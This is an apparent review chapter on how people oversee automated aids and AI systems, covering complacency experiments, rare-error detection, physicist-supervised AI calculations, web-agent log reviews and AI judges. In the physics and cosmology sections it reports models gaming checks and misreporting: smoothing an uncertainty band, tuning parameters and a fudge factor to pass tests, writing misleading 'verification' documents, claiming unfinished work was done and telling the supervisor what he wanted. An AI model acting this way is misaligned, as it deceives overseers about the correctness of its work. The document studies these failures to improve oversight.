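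The operators' trust in the aid, rated on a ten-point scale, dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They did not check less as their trust returned. What a reviewer opens is therefore a better measure of whether they are still careful than a trust rating, which may be misleading.

The length of the aid's good record mattered less than the researchers expected. Among participants who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the final failure, 13.6 per cent followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 11.4 per cent of those who had seen twenty. This is some evidence against the common view that people check less the longer a machine works well. But the longest session lasted about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory such effects develop over months and years.

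### Attention, expertise and practice

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to then, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation for why someone might open a reading and not take it in. They argue that automation complacency and commission errors overlap, and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. The spacecraft simulation was designed to create this competition, since participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, both without automated help. On this account, withdrawing attention from the aid can mean opening fewer readings, or opening them all while thinking about something else.

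Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts are affected as well as novices, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent commission errors. The last conclusion seems stronger than the Berlin results, where one early failure cut commission errors from 20 to 5 per cent, but it is compatible with them if "prevent" means "eliminate". The results also suggest that experiencing a false diagnosis is more effective training than a warning. Every participant was warned, and many still followed the false diagnosis, but those who had already experienced one did better.

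The claim about experts needs more qualification. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people relying too much on AI advice and four that did not, all of which had experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Most studies that found overreliance among experts doing realistic tasks found only a weak effect. An engineer reviewing a calculation in their own field may therefore do better than the students in Berlin did, though this is not guaranteed.

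People can also err by rejecting correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, in which those who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct its errors.

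### How much checking would have been right?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers diagnosed complacency. Someone with several tasks can't and shouldn't watch one of them all the time. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would check and show that the real one checked less. Moray and Inagaki wrote, "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", which Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes when discussing accident investigations.

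The Berlin experiments partly answer this objection. Their list of necessary readings shows what a complete check of one diagnosis includes, but not how many diagnoses need one. As with the financial briefs, that depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much harm a wrong repair causes.

Suppose a full check takes 12 seconds, always works, and saves 90 seconds of running the system by hand whenever the diagnosis is wrong. (These times are invented, although a repair in the simulation does take 60 seconds.) Checking then saves time overall only if more than 12/90 of diagnoses, or 13 per cent, are wrong. In the first of the 2012 experiments, 1 in 19 was wrong, or about 5 per cent, so with these times a participant who accepted every diagnosis without checking would have spent less time overall than one who checked them all. If the check exposes only two in three false diagnoses, because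 people look at the information without taking it in, the break-even rate rises to 20 per cent.

Full checking is right when a crew's oxygen supply is at stake. If a wrong repair is as bad as losing ten minutes, a check that always works is worthwhile at any error rate above 2 per cent. The participants had to guess whether the stakes were that high. They knew that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and they had instructions to check, so skipping readings was a breach even where it might have been efficient.

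*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did the sort of calculation Moray and Inagaki asked for. It assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, computed the best one, and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. In that task, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which is consistent with complacency, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

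The objection is strongest against experiments that only count missed failures, and it applies to some extent to the 60 per cent score of 2008. It is much weaker for the participants who opened every reading and still missed the contradiction. They spent the time needed for a check but got no protection from it, which is hard to describe as an efficient use of attention.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

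People who search images for rare targets also fail to notice targets they look at. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for forbidden items in artificial baggage scans. When the share of bags containing one fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews later laboratory work in which untrained observers missed 40 per cent or more of the targets in some experiments where at most one image in ten contained one.

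Researchers used a baggage-screening game to study much rarer targets. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted these in only 27 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs among radiologists and airport security officers.

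If the same thing happens when people review AI-drafted work, the chance that they miss an error rises as the drafts get better, even in the steps they check. Better drafts would still leave fewer errors in the accepted work, but those errors would fall by a smaller factor than the errors in the drafts. In the baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer and people missed four times as large a share of them, so the number of missed targets fell by a factor of about 12 instead of 50.

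Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the remedy depends on the cause. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who rarely see a target start answering too fast, and that many catch their own mistake if they can take back the last answer. If so, an "undo" button would solve much of the problem. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present 10 or 50 per cent of the time, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Someone whose mind had wandered would not realise they had made a mistake, so the button would not help.

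The most effective remedies make reviewers encounter errors more often. Wolfe's group tried several measures, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts with many targets and feedback on each answer raised detection, and they also produced more false alarms. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026), people on a crowdsourcing platform labelled medical images, looking for abnormal cells. These cells appeared in 20 per cent of the unlabelled images throughout. When the practice images with known answers contained a balanced mix of normal and abnormal cells, people missed fewer abnormal cells in the unlabelled images.

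Both results are consistent with the early false diagnosis in Berlin, and they give seeded errors a use besides measuring detection. But the benefit isn't guaranteed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with inserted test cases detected no more cancers than having two people read each image.

Researchers have begun to study these questions in language models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) puts a model in the position of the Berlin students. The model looks for security flaws in code with the help of a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, and the study examines whether the model relies too much on the tool's assurances. It also tests remedies modelled on those for people, such as independent verification and having the model commit to a verdict before it sees the tool's. Committing first might also have helped the three students who remembered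 a normal nitrogen flow, because they would have had to interpret the reading before they knew what value the aid's diagnosis implied.

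## Physics calculations: two researchers supervise an AI system

The researchers in the experiments on financial briefs and life-support systems knew the right answers, but nobody knows the answer to a research calculation in advance. Most of what is known about errors in these calculations therefore comes from the people who supervised the work. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) is an unusually frank account by Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who spent the last two weeks of December 2025 getting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a particle physics paper.

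Schwartz limited himself to giving Claude text prompts. He did not edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he did pass on work by two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. He picked a problem that was suited to a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step. Claude finished a first round of tasks in about two and a half hours and had a professional-looking 20-page draft within days. Getting the results right took about another week.

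### The calculation

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can produce a quark, an antiquark and one or more gluons. Each of these turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. The C-parameter is a single number that describes the shape of the whole event:

C = (3/Q²) × sum over all pairs of particles of E₁E₂ sin²θ

Here Q is the total energy, E₁ and E₂ are the energies of the two particles in a pair, and θ is the angle between them. Two particles flying in opposite directions give C = 0. Three particles give at most 3/4, when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120 degrees. Each of the three pairs then contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/12 to the sum.

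A value above 3/4 requires a fourth particle. The simplest approximation has only three, so its prediction drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next approximation allows a fourth but produces a false spike just above 3/4, because it contains logarithms of the distance from 3/4, which grow without limit as that distance shrinks. Physicists call this point a Sudakov shoulder and remove the spike by resummation, which means adding up the largest logarithms from every order of approximation.

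Resummation requires a factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. A hard function describes the production of the three jets, a jet function for each jet describes radiation along it, and a soft function describes low-energy radiation in all directions. The rest of the paper depends on this formula.

### Errors in the routine parts

Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band around the final curve to show how much the prediction changes when one varies the somewhat arbitrary energy scales in the hard, jet and soft parts. Claude dropped the variations in the hard part because they seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The figure looked the way a physicist would hope. By then Claude no longer found any mistakes when Schwartz asked it to double-check. He doesn't explain exactly what made him suspect the band,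 except that the plots were "too good".

Nobody could have told from the look of the figure whether the band was right, because the corrected version looks similar. For the published paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), Claude computed the curve for a grid of 495 combinations of settings and drew the band around the valid ones. Near the shoulder, the band extends about 15 to 20 per cent either way. Leaving out the hard variations can narrow such a band but never widen it, so the error could only make the prediction look more certain than it was.

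*Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, describes similar substitutions in another case. An expert using GPT-5 to model how burning spreads through fusion fuel had to reject coarse approximations that the model had silently used in place of full numerical solutions.

The next error concerned the soft function, which depends on how much a low-energy gluon raises C. Claude's draft asserted, without deriving it, that C rises in proportion to the gluon's energy. The published formula is

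Increase in C = 3/2 × (gluon's energy / total energy) × sin²ψ

where ψ is the angle between the gluon and the plane of the three jets. A gluon with 2 per cent of the energy raises C by 0.03 if it flies straight out of the plane, by 0.0075 at 30 degrees, and by nothing (to this accuracy) if it stays in the plane. The draft was right about the energy but ignored the direction.

This step had looked safe because the soft function was supposed to be straightforward. The set-up seemed off to Schwartz, so he told Claude to start over. Claude then found that two lines of the draft simply asserted the result. GPT solved the integral that followed, and Claude put the solution into the paper.

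A third error was a stray log(4π). Calculations of this kind produce infinite terms, which physicists subtract using a convention called MS-bar. The convention also removes a constant that accompanies them, the logarithm of 4π, or about 2.5. None of the three models seemed able to apply the convention correctly. A reviewer could easily skip this step as routine bookkeeping, especially if three models agreed on it. Schwartz found the problem by going through the detailed calculations himself.

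A wrong constant can also cause errors in later work. The published curves don't use the constant terms of the hard, jet and soft functions, but the paper supplies them for the next, more accurate calculation. If the log(4π) had ended up in one of those terms, the curves would still have been correct, but whoever continued the work would have inherited the error.

Claude made many other mistakes. It got factors of 2 wrong, left forgotten sections in the draft, and said it was ready for the second stage when it had done 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. Schwartz calls most of the mistakes minor. Some minor ones remained after his review. The main text of *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* gives the product of two jet directions as 3, while an appendix gives the correct value, 3/2. The conclusion has a factor of 4, which belongs to a rescaled variable,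 in the soft contribution to C where the derivation has 3/2. Both errors seem harmless because the detailed calculation uses the right values.

### The error in the central formula

The most damaging error was in the factorization formula, which Claude had carried over unchanged from a different physical system. That system was probably thrust or heavy jet mass, two other measures of an event's shape, since Schwartz and two colleagues had earlier developed the method for the shoulders in those two measures.

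For those two measures, the jet function depends only on a jet's total mass, but for the C-parameter it also depends on the direction in which the jet splits. A split within the plane of the three jets doesn't raise C above 3/4, while a split at right angles to the plane has the greatest effect on C. The paper therefore needed jet functions that nobody had calculated before.

Schwartz didn't notice the problem at first. The formula "looked good and was natural", and it took him hours to verify what was wrong. His earlier work may have made the error harder to see, since the copied formula would have looked familiar. Once he knew, he only had to tell Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude then corrected the formula and recalculated the results.

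Schwartz may have had an earlier warning, when he questioned a term containing ln 3 and Claude admitted that it had only been "masking the problem". In the published paper, the ln 3 terms from the new jet functions and the soft function cancel exactly. If one puts the ordinary jet functions back into the published formulas, the soft function's term no longer cancels, and one of the two coefficients that determine the behaviour near the shoulder changes from about 7.8 to −4.6. It isn't clear that this was the term Schwartz had questioned, but it would fit his exchange with Claude.

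This case counts against the simple thesis that the dangerous errors are in the steps reviewers judge unimportant. Schwartz knew the formula was central to the paper, but when he read it, he missed the error and took the formula to be correct.

Under Koopman's rule for dividing time, the two judgements can have the same effect. Suppose an error in the central formula would do 1,000 units of harm and the reviewer puts its chance at 0.1 per cent, while an error in a side calculation would do 50 units and has a chance of 5 per cent. The central formula then gets a weight of 1 and the side calculation 2.5. A reviewer short of time would check the side calculation and not the formula, despite knowing that the paper depends on the formula.

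The smaller errors fit the thesis better, though most were in steps that seemed routine rather than unimportant. The soft function, for example, is one of the paper's core ingredients. The log(4π) comes closest to a detail that a reviewer might accept unchecked as both routine and unimportant.

A paper that the physicist Steve Hsu based on work by GPT-5 also got past its reviewers and was published in *Physics Letters B*. Even according to a critical post, *We are in the era of Science Slop*, the paper was unnecessary but there was no reason to believe it was wrong. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim looked at it and realised only "after a while" that it was nonsense, according to *Theoretical Physics Slop*.

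### Which checks worked

Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to make, so he led it through the standard ones in his field. One tests that the final prediction does not depend on the arbitrary energy scale at which the hard, jet and soft parts meet, which requires the three parts' dependence on that scale to cancel. Another tests that the resummed formula reproduces the known logarithms when expanded to a fixed order of approximation. Each check exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude took about five minutes for each check, while a student who didn't know how to do them might have needed two weeks.

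Such tests don't require the reviewer to guess which step is wrong, because an error in any ingredient can make them fail, even one that looks natural. But the tests can't detect errors that cancel out or wrong constants that don't enter the comparison.

These tests also fail to catch errors if the system doing the calculation can adjust it until they pass. Claude had been changing parameters to make plots match, and it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. In one piece of code, it replaced the real formula with a simple product of two factors. That product always equals the first factor when the second is 1, so the code passed the test for that case whether or not the physics was right.

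Anthropic (2026) contrasts Schwartz's close supervision with a project in which GPT-5.2 conjectured and proved a general formula for collisions of gluons. The physicists had worked out the cases with few gluons by hand, and they verified the formula against two established relations that any correct answer has to satisfy. When strict tests apply to the whole result, less depends on which steps someone reads. (A machine-checked proof goes further and leaves no inference to choose.)

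For the C-parameter, Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in much more detail than the paper contains, then had GPT and Gemini check the work. Writing out the steps lets a reader test an assertion like the one about soft radiation. The models also caught one another's errors, and Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed the same terms.

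Adding more models helps less when they all miss the same errors. In an invented example, each model misses 40 per cent of errors. If they miss them independently, three models together overlook 6.4 per cent. But if one error in ten is of a kind no model can detect, perhaps because they were all trained on the same textbooks, and each model still misses 40 per cent of the rest, three models overlook about 16 per cent and six still overlook just over 10 per cent. Having another model solve the problem afresh, as GPT did with the soft integral, may help more than having it read a finished derivation, because it can't follow the reasoning on the page. Another option is to have a model look for flaws in the derivation.

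Schwartz also asked Claude to check repeatedly, because it tended to stop after finding one error. He recommends continuing until nothing new turns up. However, Claude had stopped finding errors before Schwartz discovered the false uncertainty band, so a check that finds nothing is weak evidence that the work is correct. When Schwartz pressed too hard, Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, even if it wasn't justified.

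Schwartz banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" when Claude used them to skip steps. Claude had to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. Schwartz lists the rule among the tricks that worked, but says that standing instructions of this kind helped only a little with honest verification. The published paper still uses "this becomes" in its derivation of the new jet functions, although the step it introduces is correct.

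### A cosmology module that passed its tests

In April 2026, another physicist supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while it built CLAX-PT, software that predicts how matter and galaxies cluster. The agent could compare its results with those of an established program, CLASS-PT. The work took 12 days and 57 sessions, and the physicist later classified 15 supervision events.

By the physicist's count, the agent resolved ten of these on its own by working until its numbers matched the reference. Two more required the physicist's knowledge of the field, and the tests missed the remaining three. One of the ten, though, was a false correction that the agent itself had added and later had to remove, so nine would be a fairer count.

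The design of the code wasted the most work. Galaxies preserve a faint regular pattern in their spacing, which their later movements have partly blurred. The amount of blurring depends on the direction relative to the observer's line of sight, and the agent's design could not represent that. For 33 of the 57 sessions, the agent adjusted coefficients within this design. A shared log kept it from trying the same thing twice, so each session looked like orderly progress, but no choice of coefficients could have worked. Asking the agent to reconsider its approach didn't help. It redesigned the code only after the physicist brought up direction-dependent blurring.

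The false correction was a factor of 0.27. With it, the results agreed with the reference to within 1 per cent across nine spectra and hundreds of scales. But the agent had tuned the factor to the same model universe that the tests used. The factor did not correspond to anything in the theory and would have given wrong predictions for any other model universe.

The physicist had a rule against such fudge factors and asked whether this one appeared anywhere in CLASS-PT. It didn't, and setting it to zero pushed some of the errors above 1 per cent, which showed that it had been compensating for a defect in the design. The agent replaced the factor with a proper derivation within an hour.

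Choosing what to test also determines what goes unchecked. The agent tested many outputs for one universe but did not test any other universe someone might want to study. Adding more spectra for the same universe would have made the result look better supported without testing the doubtful part. The physicist therefore recommends testing at several different settings and routinely setting every tuned number to an extreme value to see what breaks. Another proposal is to call in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have brought the design problem to the physicist's attention at around session 30 instead of 56.

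Both cases are single projects described by their supervisors, and Schwartz wrote his account for the website of the company that made the model. Neither supervisor counted all the steps, so the accounts can't provide an error rate for the remaining steps. The cosmology project is also biased because the physicist intervened only when the agent was stuck. The record of who solved what depends partly on memory because the session transcripts no longer exist.

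### Newer models

Models from the second half of 2026 make far fewer errors in this kind of physics. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an average score of 98.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 on questions about quantum field theory, the subject of Schwartz's paper. Opus 4.6, one version after the model Schwartz used, averaged 85.3 per cent. The stronger models now rarely make conceptual errors. Their remaining errors include wrong calculations, answers to a different question, and familiar textbook results given in place of the required one. The last kind closely resembles the error in Schwartz's central formula, and a reviewer who knows the textbook is likely to find it natural too.

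Errors in setting up a problem may also be more common than errors in solving it. *PhysElite* (2026) classified 100 wrong answers by Opus 4.6 to olympiad-level physics problems. About two thirds came from misreading the situation, misapplying a physical law or getting the geometry wrong. Algebra errors accounted for 18 per cent and purely numerical errors for 6 per cent. A reviewer who accepted the set-up and rechecked only the algebra and arithmetic would have missed most of the errors.

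In supervised projects from late 2026, people and AI systems still caught small but consequential errors. In *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a study of the light from stars, the team rejected an evaluation method that didn't fit the problem. An AI agent's analysis turned up an odd response to magnesium, and the human supervisors approved reporting it. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) includes the log of a physics paper that AI agents wrote and reviewed in 46 steps. At step 33, the reviewing agent found a claim that two values agreed to within one standard error, when they differed by 1.83. It also found that the code for a new figure used a fixed number instead of the actual count of measurements. A hurried human reader might well miss both errors, though the log contains only what the agents themselves reported.

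As the models improve, supervisors also have to doubt their own answers. The physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected 50 research problems with previously unpublished solutions for a test called *TheoPhysEval* (2026). Each problem takes a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent at first marking, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

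The researchers then showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong, and it maintained that the humans were mistaken. Several of the physicists rechecked their work and found small errors, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, according to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. If corrections to the human solutions account for the whole increase in Astra's score, about five of the 50 human solutions were wrong. A supervisor who expects to know the answer, as Schwartz did, can therefore reject a correct step because of an error in their own work.

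## Web agents' action logs and AI-drafted patient messages: what human checkers miss

Schwartz could catch many of Claude's errors because he knew the physics. People who send an AI system to look up prices or fill a shopping cart often don't know the right answer, and may have little besides the system's log to judge by. Such a system, called a *web agent*, operates a browser by itself and records its plan, actions and reasons as it works, usually with screenshots. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce this material faster than anyone can review it, and that people who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention.

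*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check these logs, with 12 participants each. All worked for a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft.

### A pizza, some recipes and an aquarium

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could watch it work, change its plan or take over the browser. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a cooking site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

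The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two. Whether this error was unexamined or missed depends on whether reading the agent's own description of a step counts as examining it. In the spacecraft simulations, by contrast, the readings came from the plant, not from the aid that people were checking.

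At the aquarium, the most common problem was the price of a child's ticket. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

An estimate like this can matter more than it seems to. Suppose, using invented prices, that two adult tickets cost $40 each, the agent guesses $30 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old gets in free, and annual passes for the family cost $250. Tickets for four visits would cost $440, so the passes save $190. If the five-year-old's ticket really costs $20, the passes save only $150, and the agent's figure is 27 per cent too high. The $10 error counts four times, once per visit, and the savings it distorts are much smaller than the ticket total.

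The agent also made choices nobody had asked it to make. Of the three participants who noticed that the aquarium's prices vary by day, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one weekends only. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers counted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, and even with this lenient marking, 10 of the 12 results were wrong.

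Several participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the log only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. A guessed ticket price of $30 seems plausible, so it would give them no reason to open the log. Others saw a problem and dismissed it. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough", which may well be right for someone looking for dinner ideas.

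### A sensible plan with a wrong step in it

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so the second study tried three kinds of summary. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The *citation* design was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for the answer, such as setting a train ticket search to Friday, and ticked those the agent had met according to its log. Below them, it listed the agent's assumptions, for instance that a family buying museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

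The researchers made these summaries by hand. Participants then judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. The full log was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

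Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Another found it logical for the agent to go to the website and look in the staff directory. But an agent can open the right page and copy the wrong line. A flowchart showing that the agent looked up a price is some evidence that its plan was good, but hardly any evidence that the price is right.

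Looking at the process did help participants catch errors in the plan itself. One caught a wrong answer by noticing that the agent had never read a review to see whether its writer had a child, as the task required. Reviewers go wrong when they assume that the agent carried out a sound plan correctly. Software developers do something similar when they treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, a phrase Mitchell and colleagues quote.

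The specification did best, but each design had its own tasks, so its tasks may have been easier. People also spent longer on it and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. This extra checking may explain some of its advantage.

### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the log. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had found too little information about, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Participants could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the passage and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain log. Half of the answers were wrong.

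Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as *Hedges' g*, which makes it possible to compare results in different units, such as seconds and rating points:

g = correction × (average with new interface − average with plain log) / standard deviation

When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the plain log. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the standard deviation of about 61.7, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average, gives −0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate differences, so this is multiplied by a correction slightly below 1, giving −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

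Accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the plain log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition, and that the difference comes entirely from two correct answers they rejected when using the plain log.

When they missed an error, though, their average confidence that they had judged the answer correctly rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). The researchers suspect that the green ticks caused this. The interface based the ticks on the agent's log, so it showed one even when the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met. For the pizza order, it would have shown a tick for a side dish that wasn't in the cart.

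Participants also chose what to check partly by how easy it was to check. Nine of the 12 checked calculations and four compared screenshots with the text, but they missed errors elsewhere. Difficulty is a separate reason for skipping a step, distinct from thinking it unimportant or unlikely to be wrong. Arithmetic is easier to check than whether the agent chose the right source, and a reviewer can feel thorough without having checked the source.

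### What 12 people can show

These effect estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for g runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for the time taken to find errors, from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, and from 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence in missed errors. The interface could have made people considerably more accurate or somewhat less accurate. Of the nine intervals the study reports, only the one for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and only just. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that all answers are independent, although the same person could contribute several.

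A study in which 12 people each try both interfaces is far too small to establish that an interface doesn't help. The effect size would have to be about 0.9 for the study to have a four in five chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect size of 0.18 that reliably would take roughly 240 people, on ordinary assumptions.

A small sample can show that a kind of failure exists, and sometimes that it is common. Ten wrong results in 12 attempts at the aquarium task are compatible with a true error rate of 55 to 95 per cent, which is high even at the lower end. One failure in nine pizza orders is compatible with a rate of 2 to 44 per cent, so it shows how such an order can go wrong but is little evidence of how often. None of these rates applies to web agents in general, because the researchers picked tasks that sometimes caused errors.

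### Errors that are in no step

In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section, so its list could be incomplete even if every entry was correct.

Choosing the right steps to check doesn't help a reviewer catch such an omission. It has no row in a table of expected losses, so Koopman's rule allocates no time to it, however much time the reviewer has. One participant in the third study said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

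Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with drafted replies, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians edited them out before "sending" the replies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors.

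The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Panko and *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, both suggest that missing information is harder to notice, which would make this result surprising. But with 20 physicians and four errors, there were only 80 opportunities to catch an error. If half of those involved omissions, a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction could be due to chance. Physicians may also notice omissions more easily than other reviewers because they already have some idea of what a reply to a given patient should contain.

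The experiment may not reflect ordinary practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. But an edit may change only the tone, so it doesn't show that the physician caught the error. The drafts probably contain many errors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with patients, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context.

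### AI judges and missing facts

AI reviewers have much more trouble with omissions than with false statements. Fox and colleagues tested them on notes of medical consultations. They made a faulty copy of a complete note by removing, adding or altering one fact. An AI judge then compared each version with the transcript and gave it a verdict or a score. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would rate the faulty note worse half the time, counting each tie as half a case.

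The researchers tried eight designs for the judge. The judge rated the faulty note worse in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when they had added or altered a fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when they had removed one. Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it more likely to fault any note, complete or not. With this instruction, judges that answered yes or no flagged about 41 per cent of the incomplete notes, but also 32 per cent of the complete ones.

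*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found an even larger gap with 240 answer keys. The researchers added wrong entries to the keys and removed correct ones. AI reviewers caught 71 to 86 per cent of the wrong entries but restored only 10 to 15 per cent of the missing ones.

A judge can compare a false statement in the note with the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no statement to compare. Fox and colleagues address this by having one AI model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another then checks whether each fact is in the note. Each possible omission becomes a separate step that can be graded for importance, and the system flags a note if any fact graded critical is missing.

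With this rule, it flagged 24.6 per cent of the incomplete notes and 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. A single prompt that told a model to list the facts and then check them flagged more of both, at 36.9 per cent of the incomplete notes and 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. Both methods missed most omissions, and they almost always failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

Averaging over the list would have lost much of the benefit. Complete notes contained 95.3 per cent of the listed facts on average, and incomplete ones 92.9 per cent. With 38 facts on the list, leaving out a drug allergy barely changes the score.

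The system that used the list to check for missing facts was worse than the best ordinary judge at noticing added or altered ones. It ranked the faulty note lower in 66 per cent of pairs, compared with 94 per cent for the judge. A reviewer who works only from a list of expected facts may also miss additions and alterations, so finding both kinds of error takes two separate checks.

### Which displays help people

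The best evidence on displays comes from a larger experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). It asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by an AI model.

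| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

(The last column follows from the two before it, given that 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.)

Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, but people who read the explanations accepted most of the wrong answers as well as nearly every correct one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify the answer while telling participants that a different AI would check it. An explanation that gave the case for and against might do less harm. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another large experiment in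 which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citations made them rely less on incorrect ones.

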